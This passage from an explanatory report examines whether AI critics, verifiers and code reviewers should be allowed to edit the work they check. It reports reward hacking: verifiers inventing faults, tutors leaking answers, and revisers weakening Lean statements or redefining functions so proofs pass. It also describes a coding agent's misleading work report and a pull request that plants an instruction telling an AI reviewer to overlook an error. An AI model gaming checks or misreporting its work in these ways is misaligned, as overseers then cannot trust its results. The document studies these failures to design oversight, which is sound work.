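Separating the roles can also stop a checker from inheriting the author's assumptions. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source system for proving research results. Its developers split the prover and verifier into separate agents because the reasoning became circular when the two shared a context. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields accepted all 17.

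That is a much better record than Aletheia's on the Erdős problems, but the problems and models were different. Even after seventeen successes, the true error rate among accepted proofs could be as high as about 16%, at the 95% confidence level. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

*Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) separates the checker from the reviser even though an external check decides whether a proof is valid. The system writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. One agent, the orchestrator, assigns the work and passes on feedback. A second, the prover, writes the proof, and a third, the verifier, assesses it but never writes or modifies proofs. The verifier runs Lean on the prover's file and accepts the proof only if there are no errors and no step contains `sorry`, which tells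 Lean to skip the proof of that step for now.

Breen and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the verifier even though the prover can run the same check. The prover may run out of steps and hand over an unfinished proof, and it sometimes stops early although errors remain. Both are failures to act on available evidence, so a separate agent whose only job is to run the check can address them where a better critic would not.

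Stellar Colosseum, a Google system for long proofs, divides the work more finely (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, *STELLAR COLOSSEUM*, 2026). It plans a proof as a set of sections, writes several versions of each, and assigns critics called falsers to attack them. The prompt for a section's falser forbids repairing or rewriting. Other agents combine the drafts and must answer each serious objection by fixing the claim, weakening it, refuting the objection or carrying it forward as unresolved.

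A global verifier then reads the assembled proof. It may run code to test an identity or a boundary case, but "never to repair the proof". In the `sum_to` example, it could run the function on −3 to refute the claim, but not use 1,000 successful runs to fill the gap in the proof. It also receives the earlier objections, so that a claim doubted in one section isn't accepted as fact in the next. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviews approve it.

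The instructions also require the reviser to address the faults listed in the review, keep material that is already correct, and avoid rewriting for style. These limits matter for long documents, and one of the system's proof drafts was 75 pages long.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 300 theorems from research papers in computer science. They ran it once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash, then tried different ways of choosing between the two proofs. An automatic grader with access to the published proof scored the results.

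| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without the system | 30.3% |
| The system with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% |
| The system with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% |
| Choice based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's own verifier | 64.7% |
| Choice based on critiques by Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.0% |
| Perfect choice between the two proofs | 77.3% |

For the 71.0% result, Flash wrote eight separate critiques of the Gemini 3.1 Pro proof. The team submitted that proof if Flash judged it correct in at least five of them, and submitted Flash's own proof otherwise. The system's own verifier was less reliable, perhaps because the loop had already used its feedback to revise the proof. Those revisions had removed many of the faults it could detect, so the remaining faults were more likely to be ones it would miss. A critic from outside the loop doesn't have this problem. However, the comparison also changes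 the model and the number of critiques, and none of the runs let a verifier make repairs.

### One model trained to judge itself

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite approach and trained one model to write, assess and revise its proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem that leads others to separate the roles. A model asked to write a proof and analyze it in one go tended to claim the proof was correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They concluded that the model needed training in honest self-assessment.

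They first trained the separate verifier. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The verifier had to describe any faults and predict the score, and its reward depended on how close the prediction was.

A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults that supposedly justified that score. The team therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. After the team added this judgment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so part of it may come from analyses that the meta-verifier rated higher but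 that were no more accurate.

The proof-writing model then learned from both checkers. For each problem, it wrote a proof, an analysis of the proof and a score for itself. If the output followed the required format, its reward was

reward = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the model gave itself, and *m* is the quality of its self-analysis. The table shows the reward when *m* is 1.

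| Verifier's score | Model claims 1 | Model claims 0.5 | Model claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the model earns the most by giving itself the verifier's score. If its proof is worthless, it gets nothing for praising the proof and 0.24 for admitting that it failed. A correct proof still earns far more, so the best strategy is to find and fix the proof's faults before finishing. In practice, false praise would earn even less than the table shows, because an analysis that overlooks real faults should also lower *m*.

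The team measured the benefit of revision on 31 problems that the organizers had considered for the 2024 IMO. The model wrote a proof with a self-analysis, then revised it until it gave itself a perfect score or reached a limit on attempts. The average score rose substantially as that limit went from one to eight. When the model chose the best of 32 final proofs by its own scores, the chosen proofs also scored well above the average, so its self-assessments helped identify better proofs.

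The team's own verifier supplied these scores, and the proof-writing model was trained from a copy of a verifier, so the two could miss the same errors. The contest results are better evidence because mathematicians graded them. Using much more computing, the model solved five of the six IMO problems from 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. In these runs, one model did all the writing and checking. It started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each proof 64 times, and stopped early only if a proof passed all 64 checks.

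DeepSeek's results show that a critic allowed to revise can still judge its own work strictly, at least in contest mathematics. It learned this strictness from separate checkers that set the rewards during training, and those checkers learned from human experts. Much of the separation between checker and reviser therefore happens during training rather than use. A developer who gives an ordinary chat model the same three jobs without that training might get a model as overconfident as the one Shao and colleagues started with.

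### What a formal proof checker protects

All the verifiers above except Ax-Prover's read proofs in ordinary language and can fill gaps by mistake. Lean, by contrast, rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones and the rules of logic, even if every mathematician would accept it. When Breen and colleagues used Ax-Prover with a cryptography researcher to translate a recent result into Lean, the work exposed a subtle gap in the original argument.

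When Lean checks the proof, it matters much less who repairs it. The author, the critic or a third model can rewrite any part of it, and a bad edit will fail the check. If the system also keeps the last version that passed, revision can't turn a valid proof into an invalid one. Tests provide similar protection when models repair code, but they cover only the inputs somebody thought of, whereas a Lean proof covers every case in the statement.

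Even a checker that fills gaps in a proof can be useful if its additions are also checked. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), an agent called Rethlas first produces a proof in ordinary language. One part of Rethlas writes and revises the proof, and another only checks it. A second agent, Archon, then translates the proof into Lean and fills any gaps it finds. Archon has to write out each missing step for Lean to check, which avoids the danger of a checker filling gaps silently.

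Lean does not check whether a statement is the one the author wanted to prove. Suppose the author writes the claim about `sum_to` in Lean for all integers. No valid proof exists, because the claim fails at −3. A reviser that may edit the whole file could add the condition that n is at least 0, and the proof would pass. That might be the right correction, but it changes the theorem, so the author should decide whether to accept it. A reviser could also add a condition that no number satisfies, such as n < n. Lean would then accept any conclusion, because no number could be a counterexample.

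Some systems change the statement on purpose. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a research mode in which copies of GPT-5 propose conjectures and try to prove them. If a proof refutes the conjecture, an agent called the refiner reverses the statement to match the proof. This is sensible when the system is looking for any interesting truth, but a user who had asked for a proof of a particular claim would need to know about the reversal.

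A mismatch can also arise before any proof exists, when a person or model translates the problem into Lean. Breen and colleagues cite a collection of 57,000 problems translated by models. Its creators reported that 93.5% of the statements were accurate after filtering, which would leave about 3,700 inaccurate ones, and later analyses found errors of meaning in the collection. In the Erdős trial, 50 of the 63 technically correct solutions relied on an unintended reading of the problem. If someone had translated those unintended readings into Lean, it could have certified all 50 solutions.

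This risk remains as formal proofs become more common. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August 2026, all with Lean certificates. The certificates remove the need to check each step by hand, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statements express the original problems. This is usually much less work than checking the proofs, because a statement may be only a few lines long even when its proof runs to many pages.

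A developer can therefore let the reviser change the proof freely and lock the statement. The definitions must be locked too, because if the reviser could redefine `sum_to` to return n(n + 1)/2, the original claim would become true for −3 with its wording unchanged, and Lean would accept a proof of a theorem about a different function.

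## Critics trained on the revisions they cause

Developers can forbid a critic to edit and still train it on the results of editing. Another model revises the work using the critique, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is better. McAleese and colleagues instead trained CriticGPT on comparisons between critiques. *RL4F* (2023), an early example of training on revisions, trained a small critic to help GPT-3. GPT-3 made the revisions but was left unchanged, so training took much less compute than retraining it would have. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to code, rewarding a critic when another model, also left unchanged, made corrections that worked.

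### Rewarding the better revision

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call their version Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization:

1. The author answers a request.
2. The critic writes four critiques of the answer.
3. The author writes five revisions for each critique.
4. A judge model compares each revision with the original answer. It does this twice, in opposite orders, because judges can favor a text for its position.
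5. Training makes the critic more likely to write critiques that earned high rewards. The author stays the same.

The reward for a critique is the share of comparisons that its revisions win, with a tie counting as half:

reward = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / comparisons

Suppose the critic writes two critiques of the buggy `sum_to`, and the author revises the function five times for each. To keep the numbers small, assume the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, so each revision counts once.

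| Critique | Better | Equal | Worse | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop leaves out n | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.5/5 = 0.9 |
| `total` is a vague name | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5/5 = 0.5 |

The second critique missed the bug. In one revision, the author noticed the bug anyway. In three, it only renamed the variable `total`, and in another it renamed `total` in only two of its three places, which broke the function.

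Training also keeps the critic close to its original behavior, and a number *β* sets how close. Ideally, training multiplies the odds of the first critique relative to the second by *e* raised to the power (0.9 − 0.5)/*β*. If *β* is 0.2, those odds become about 7.4 times what they were.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained another critic on a judge model's preferences between critiques, without using any revisions. The table shows results for critics based on LLaMA-2-7B. The second column shows GPT-4's preferences, with ties counted as half.

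| Critique given to the author | Revision preferred to the original | Grade-school math, correct | Short Python tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | 42.1% | 35.8% |
| None (direct revision) | 72.6% | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| From the untrained critic | 70.8% | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| From the critic trained on preferred critiques | 72.3% | 55.3% | 36.4% |
| From the critic trained on revisions | 81.1% | 64.3% | 39.7% |

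Only the critic trained on revisions clearly beat direct revision. The last two columns rely on known answers and tests, so the judge's preferences alone don't explain the gain.

People's opinions of a critique were a poor guide to its effect on the revision. In a test with larger critics, evaluators preferred the critique from the revision-trained critic 38% of the time and the one from the preference-trained critic 29.5% of the time. The gap was wider for the resulting revisions, at 47.5% to 27%. On conversation tasks, evaluators liked the preference-trained critic's critiques better. Yu and colleagues found that those critiques were often more thorough but gave vaguer suggestions.

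### Rewarding the verdict too

A critic also has to recognize when work needs no revision. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a critic can give correct verdicts without giving useful advice. The researchers first trained a critic on about 10,000 example critiques with correct verdicts. On solutions to AIME 2025, a set of 30 difficult problems for high-school students, its verdicts were correct 80.6% of the time, compared with 51.8% when the untrained model judged its own solutions. Yet after revision, the model that wrote the solutions was right only 15.0% of the time, barely above the 14.4% it achieved with no critic. The critic often reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, and much of its advice was too vague to act on.

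They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that has two parts:

reward = *v* + *λs*

Here *v* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part, *s*, is the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer, and it counts only when the critic has correctly rejected a wrong solution. Setting *λ* to 0 rewards verdicts alone, while 1 rewards both. With *λ* at 1, a critic that rejects a wrong solution earns 1.25 if two of the eight revisions succeed and 1 if none do. A critic that approves a wrong solution earns 0.

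In *RefCritic*, rewarding verdicts alone raised accuracy after revision to 19.6%, and adding the revision reward for the last part of training raised it to 21.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better verdicts, which matter a lot in this system because the model that writes the solutions revises only those the critic rejects. With a stronger model based on DeepSeek-R1, adding the revision reward raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3% but did not help on two other sets of problems. The paper has no run that rewarded revisions alone.

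*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did test that case, using three rewards based only on the author's answers before and after revision. Two of them, which rewarded a correct final answer or a change in correctness, made the critic too timid. It learned to leave correct answers alone, which lowered the damage rate, but the repair rate hardly improved. The third gave 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a correct one, which made the critic too aggressive. The repair rate rose, but the damage rate did not fall much. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

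To solve this, they trained the critic on verdicts first and then on verdicts and revisions together. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on competition math problems, with the method of Xie and colleagues as the revision-only comparison.

| Critic's training | Accuracy after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Example critiques only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Reward for revisions | 46.1% | 69.3% |
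| Reward for verdicts | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Reward for verdicts, then for both | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The verdict-only critic judged answers much better than the revision-only critic, but the author did about equally well with either. The comparison is imperfect because the revision-only critic learned through a different algorithm and the verdict-only critic went through only one of the two stages. In a closer comparison, Xi and colleagues kept the first stage but removed from the second everything that protected verdicts. Accuracy after revision fell from 48.6% to 47.3%, and the share of correct verdicts fell from 82.8% to 77.7%.

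When the system used an answer key to identify wrong answers, accuracy rose to 50.2% with the revision-only critic and 53.3% with the critic trained on both. The revision-only critic must therefore have given less useful advice, in addition to poor verdicts.

Revision rewards can still teach some judgment. Yu and colleagues never rewarded verdicts, but their LLaMA-2-7B critic improved from 59.5% to 67.1% on a test of choosing the better of two answers. Choosing between answers may be easier to learn from revisions than deciding whether a single answer is correct, since the training compares pairs of answers.

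### Weak critics and strong revisers

A critic might be able to help with a problem it cannot solve. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticize a larger one's answers. The critic only had to point the reviser in a useful direction, for example by noting a missing condition. It did not have to give a verdict, find every error or supply the answer. For `sum_to`, "check the last number in the loop" would be enough.

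The largest gain was on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, met them 61.6% of the time on its first attempt and 72.1% after revising with critiques from a model about a quarter of its size. On graduate-level science questions, Phi-4's accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B solved 24 of 60 AIME problems by itself. With its critiques, Qwen3-8B went from 43 correct answers to 45, a difference that could easily be luck. Jin and colleagues did not include direct revision, so some of these gains may have come from giving the larger model a second attempt.

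They also used revisions to decide which critiques to learn from. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a separate check for relevance. They then trained the larger model to give, without a critique, the answer it would have given with one. Its average success on the instructions rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. On science questions, a different model's score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% midway through training but fell to 39.3% by the end.

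Jin and colleagues intend the method for tasks too hard for the weak model to judge. But the filter depends on checking whether the revised answer is correct, and on the hardest tasks there may be no way to tell.

### Critics that hand over the answer

All these methods treat a successful revision as evidence of a good critique. This can go wrong if the critic solves the problem itself. If it says that `sum_to` should return n(n + 1)/2, the author can copy the formula, and the critic gets the full reward without mentioning the loop.

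The clearest measurements of this behavior come from AI tutors trained in a similar way. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had a tutor talk to a simulated student and rewarded the tutor when the student solved the problem. With only this reward, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training. Adding a penalty for giving away the solution cut this to 10.6%. But the student's success rate then rose by 25.3 percentage points instead of 36.2, presumably because many of the successes without the penalty were copied.

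In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried to make copying useless. After the conversation, they gave the simulated student a new version of the problem and hid everything the tutor had written. A tutor with 4 billion parameters still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Doing so no longer helped, but it did no harm either, so training did not discourage it. When they added a fixed penalty for any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or stated something false, the share of conversations with a giveaway fell to 31%. The student learned about as much with the penalty as without it. These figures come from one training run per condition.

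Models that haven't been trained on a student's success seem to leak the answer less often. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) reports that no more than 5% of the replies from a range of models leaked the answer, even when the models had the full solution. A rate per reply will be lower than a rate per conversation, but the contrast still suggests that the reward is the main cause of the leaks.

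Some teams filter out critiques that could reveal the answer. Tang, Xiang and colleagues removed example critiques that risked giving away the solution before they began reinforcement learning. One variant in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) drops any comment that contains the reference answer unless the student's own solution also contains it.

A filter that looks for the final answer won't catch a critique that gives away the whole method. But giving away the fix isn't always a fault. For example, "The bound should be `n + 1`" both identifies the bug in `sum_to` and fixes it, and a critic could hardly explain the bug without implying the fix.

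### Revisers that succeed anyway

A strong reviser can also improve the work despite a useless critique. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, revisions made without a critique scored 72.6%, so a score of 70% with a particular critique would not be evidence that the critique had helped. When Kim and colleagues gave the same drafts and critiques to larger revisers, the average improvement grew by 0.31 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale.

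Critiques that had done harm could still be followed by good revisions. Where possible, Jin and colleagues picked a critique that had led Phi-4 to spoil a correct answer, then reused it for 16 attempts at the same task. At least one revised answer succeeded on 88.0% of the instruction tasks, compared with 77.8% for 16 answers without revision. On the science questions, the figures were 83.3% and 83.8%, so revision brought no benefit there.

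This problem is less serious for training than for judging a single critique. In training, several critiques of the same draft go to the same reviser, whose own ability tends to raise all their scores. The critic learns mainly from the differences between those scores. Luck can still distort the differences when each critique leads to only a few revisions, as it did for the complaint about `total`. If the reviser ignores critiques, there are no meaningful differences to learn from.

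To guard against this, Kim and colleagues judge the critique and the revision together. Their judge model receives the request, draft, critique and revision, and assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, and whether that aspect of the work improved. As described earlier, the critic they trained this way raised writing scores by 2.78 points. Critics rewarded only for better revisions raised them by 2.11, and those rewarded only for critiques that looked good by 1.90.

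*ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, rewards the critic for accurate scores and gives an extra reward for feedback only if the revision is verifiably better. This discourages generic comments, but the critic would still earn the extra reward if the revision improved by luck.

### Flaws that the reviser cannot fix

A critique can be correct and still earn no reward because the reviser can't carry it out. Kim and colleagues give the example of a martial-arts story that was supposed to be shaped by calligraphy. An 8-billion-parameter critic proposed a few local changes, such as adding a rival, and the reviser made most of them. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. A judge rated the larger critic's critique 9.00 out of 10 and the smaller critic's 8.33.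 But it rated how well the reviser followed each critique at 3.50 for the larger critic and 8.75 for the smaller one.

The team selected this case and three others to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how common it is. But the reward does favor advice that suits the reviser. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained three critics for different revisers and used their critiques to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's writing score rose by 3.63 points with the critic trained for it and by 2.29 with the one trained for a smaller Llama model.

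Fitting the advice to the reviser makes sense if the only goal is a better draft, but in oversight it could hide the most serious flaws. No edit can settle what `sum_to` should do with negative numbers. If the critic raises that question and the author leaves the code unchanged, every comparison is a tie and the reward is 0.5. A complaint that leads to a slightly neater function could get a higher reward. Kim and colleagues' combined judgment doesn't solve this, because it also requires the work to improve.

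The verdict reward in *RefCritic* partly preserves the incentive to criticize flaws that the author can't repair. A critic that correctly rejects a wrong solution still earns 1 point if all eight revisions fail, so it is rewarded for reporting that something is wrong. It has less incentive to explain the flaw, because only successful revisions reward the explanation.

### A stake in the edit

In this design, the critic doesn't edit the work, so the reviser can still reject a false criticism and the record shows who made each change. The critic also doesn't approve the result. During training, an answer key, a set of tests or a judge model does that. The training can work even when the judge and the critic are the same model. In one variant, Yu and colleagues used the model they were training as the critic to judge the revisions too, and GPT-4 rated the results about as highly as those obtained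 with stronger judges.

Under this design, the critic's reward depends on whether the work is edited. With Yu and colleagues' formula, a critic that finds nothing wrong with an excellent answer can expect a reward of about 0.5, because an unchanged answer ties with itself. If it suggests a change and the judge prefers four of the five revisions, it gets 0.8. Any weakness in the judge, such as a preference for longer answers, then gives the critic an incentive to criticize good work. *RefCritic* avoids this by giving the critic full reward for approving a correct solution.

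A critic trained on the revisions it causes can also learn to discourage changes, as happened with two of the rewards in Xi and colleagues' experiments. A developer who uses such a critic should therefore find out what reward it received for leaving correct work alone and for reporting flaws that nobody fixed.

The reviser's independence also matters. Xi and colleagues trained their reviser to follow critiques, which helps when a critique is right but makes the reviser less likely to resist a wrong one. If the critic writes a new line of code and the reviser copies it, the critic has in effect made the edit, although the line's source is still on record.

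## AI code review in software projects

Programmers have long reviewed one another's work, so most software teams already record who wrote each line of code and who accepted it. AI systems now take part in these reviews.

A commit is a saved set of changes that carries its author's name. A developer usually makes commits on a branch, a separate version of the code, and then opens a pull request, which asks the team to merge the branch into the main version. Reviewers attach comments to particular lines. A comment can include a suggested change, which is replacement text that someone can commit with a click. An approval is a reviewer's formal consent, and many teams require one before merging.

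Suppose a developer opens a pull request containing the buggy `sum_to`. A reviewer comments that the loop leaves out n and suggests `range(1, n + 1)`. The developer commits the suggestion, the reviewer approves the pull request, and the developer merges it. If the function later fails, the record shows who wrote it, who proposed the correction and who accepted it.

### What the products may change

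Copilot code review is an AI reviewer from GitHub, a company that hosts software projects. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, it accounts for more than a fifth of all code reviews on GitHub. By default it works at level three of the permission scale. GitHub explains in its user instructions that Copilot comments on the code, rates the severity of each problem and suggests a change where it can. A developer decides whether to commit the suggestion.

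The developer can also click "Fix with Copilot" to hand the comment to Copilot's coding agent. The developer chooses whether the agent adds a commit to the same pull request or opens a new one. GitHub's separate tool for security flaws, Copilot Autofix, was at level three when it came out in 2024. It proposed a patch that a developer could accept, edit or dismiss.

*Bugbot*, a reviewer from the company behind the Cursor code editor, can start a fix without being asked. When automatic fixing is on, it passes the bugs it finds to a separate agent. That agent tests its changes on its own machine, as Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix* describes, and puts them either on a new branch or directly on the author's branch. CodeRabbit, another review service, can also put fixes in either place, but it writes them only when a developer asks.

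| Product and setting | Level | Who has to accept a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, default | 3 | A developer commits the suggestion |
| Copilot, "Fix with Copilot" | 4 | A developer requests the fix, and someone merges it |
| Bugbot, automatic fixing off | 3 | A developer makes or requests the change |
| Bugbot, fixes on a new branch | 4 | A developer merges the fix with a command |
| Bugbot, fixes on the author's branch | 4 | Nobody separately; it goes in with the rest of the pull request |
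| CodeRabbit, "fix comments" | 4 | A developer requests the fix, and someone merges it |

Bugbot's two settings at level four put its fixes either on a new branch or on the author's branch. A fix on the author's branch enters the product when someone merges the pull request, even if nobody has read it, while an unread fix on a new branch stays out of the product. Cursor recommends the new branch.

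Bugbot normally reviews a pull request again after every update, so with direct commits it can review a repair that it triggered. Cursor allows at most three repair attempts per pull request to prevent loops, like the one in which Gemini kept adding and removing the same `+ 1`. By default, Bugbot's findings don't block merging, but a separate setting lets a team count unresolved findings as a failed check.

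### When an AI's approval counts

According to GitHub's earlier instructions, Copilot could not approve pull requests and always left a comment instead. GitHub changed this in September 2026, as announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Every review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready. This assessment has no formal effect, but administrators can turn on a further option that lets Copilot give an approval that counts like a colleague's. The option is off by default and still in public preview. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new commit cancels the approval.

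GitHub has thus adopted part of what *The End of Code Review* proposed in June. The paper argues that an AI reviewer should be able to approve or block a pull request as a person can, under a signed identity and with an entry in the audit log.

If Copilot's approvals are turned on, a team can reach level five in a few clicks. Copilot comments on `sum_to`, a developer clicks "Fix with Copilot", and the coding agent commits the new bound. The developer asks Copilot for another review, and Copilot approves. The developer triggers each step but doesn't have to read the code. The coding agent and the reviewer are separate programs, which should at least limit self-attribution bias.

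GitHub does enforce some separation between people. Someone who asks Copilot to create a pull request can approve it, but GitHub doesn't count that approval toward the required number, so somebody else has to approve it too. However, GitHub (2026) lets Copilot review pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. The announcement about approvals mentions no exception for bot-written pull requests, so an administrator should find out how the two features interact before turning approvals on.

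A reviewer that can approve changes also needs protection against authors who would alter its instructions. Copilot takes its custom instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. An author, human or AI, could therefore submit a pull request that contains both an error and an instruction to overlook that kind of error. Bugbot instead reads its settings file from the branch that the pull request would merge into, so a pull request can't change the settings for its own review.

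Authors also can't dispute Copilot's comments, because it doesn't read replies to them. A developer can dismiss a false criticism, but Copilot may repeat it in the next review. This is a nuisance while Copilot only comments, but it would matter more to a team that relied on its approval. Bugbot, by contrast, reads earlier comments on the pull request.

### How often developers accept advice and fixes

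Cursor reports that over 35% of Bugbot's automatic fixes end up in the pull request. The rest may still have been correct, since a developer could have solved the problem another way or never looked at the fix. If the figure includes fixes that went directly onto the author's branch, some may have been counted as accepted without a developer deciding to accept them.

GitHub tracks whether developers resolve the issues that Copilot flags before they merge, but its article gives no overall resolution rate. According to the article, Copilot gives feedback in 71% of reviews and makes no comments in the rest.

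GitHub has published more about whether the comments are correct. In late 2026, it began giving each code change to several AI reviewers and combining their findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). The table shows GitHub's results for the three tiers of the service.

| Tier | Reviewers | Issues caught (estimate) | Median cost | Median time |
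|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, which vote | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | Three, and one that checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | Eight, and one that checks their findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

GitHub tested Max only on reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, so Max's results may not be comparable with the others. Balanced had the highest share of comments that identified real issues, at 75%. It leaves just over one comment per review, so if it fixed everything it flagged, it would make roughly one unneeded edit for every four reviews.

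In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. A separate reviewer that checks findings opened another file, saw that the app already handled missing products, and gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning. A critic with permission to edit might have added a redundant check before anyone looked.

Acceptance rates also don't measure the damage rate, because developers sometimes accept bad fixes. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the final program and counting a reviewer's fixes and regressions separately.

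### Real bugs that maintainers don't fix

Developers may reject a review comment even if it is correct. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared the bugs that coding agents report with those that a project's maintainers choose to fix. The team identified 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects on January 1, 2025, and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then searched those versions of the projects for bugs. Agents searching a whole project at once found fewer than 1% of the 2,457 bugs, so the team had them examine a small group of files at a time.

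Even then, the best run found only 20.8% of the bugs. At most 8.1% of the bugs reported in any run matched one that maintainers had fixed. Yet most of the other reports were correct. A panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each bug on realistic input, confirmed 84% of those it could decide. A person who independently graded 180 reports agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict.

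Part of the mismatch arises because maintainers had not finished fixing the bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that only 26% to 47% of a perfect bug finder's reports would have matched a fix, since maintainers would fix the other bugs in later years. But they also estimate that, at the current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would stay unfixed for at least a decade.

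The agents also tended to report different kinds of bugs from those the maintainers fixed. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' reports and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of input made up 8% of the reports and 18% of the fixes. The wrong bound in `sum_to` is a local mistake. Failing to accept a number typed as text would be incomplete handling of input if the documentation promised that `sum_to` accepts one. Paina and colleagues suspect that people mostly notice software that visibly fails or doesn't do what its description promises, while agents notice faulty logic whose effects are subtle.

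The number of reports makes it harder to decide what a critic should be allowed to fix. The run that found the most bugs produced 8,285 reports, or about 414 per project. Maintainers had fixed about 123 of the original bugs per project in 18 months. Letting the critic fix everything it found would let it set the project's priorities, and every edit would carry some risk of damage, but limiting it to reporting would leave maintainers with about 414 reports to read.

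These results come from searches of existing code. In a pull request, the code is new and its author is still working on it, so correct comments may be more welcome. A person who checked 100 bugs from the reference list rejected 12, so the list also has errors.

### Who answers for the code

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to a survey for the *LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026* said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. The survey reached 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 completed it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if readers conclude that coding agents shouldn't check themselves.

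In the survey that produced the 47% figure, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% gave both answers, so the 47% figure doesn't mean that nobody else looks at the code. In addition, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags.

However, the human reviews may not be very thorough. Among respondents, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones.

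The survey also asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. So the most common answer makes someone accountable who may never have read the code. GitHub's approval rule also treats the person who requests a change much like its author.

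Such a person has little to go on if something fails. A reviewer can ask a colleague what a piece of code was meant to do, but *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that a model can't be questioned in this way, and that a transcript of its reasoning may be invented. An agent's report can also omit what matters. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for common mistakes, and cut the linter's output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms," which left out what the linter found.

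GitHub has made at least the reviewer's part easier to trace. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), other programs can now identify which reviews and comments came from Copilot, and which custom instructions it reported using for a comment.

### Why auditors may not keep the books

Accountants dealt with the same conflict long before AI. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act bars an accounting firm from keeping the books of a public company that it audits.

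A firm that both kept a company's books and audited them would be checking its own entries. It might overlook a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake, and it would have a motive to keep quiet about any it found. Separating the two jobs also makes fraud harder, because the bookkeeper and the auditor would both have to take part.

The rule still lets auditors point out a wrong entry and propose the correct one, but the company decides whether to record it. That puts an auditor at level three on the permission scale, like Copilot in its default setting.

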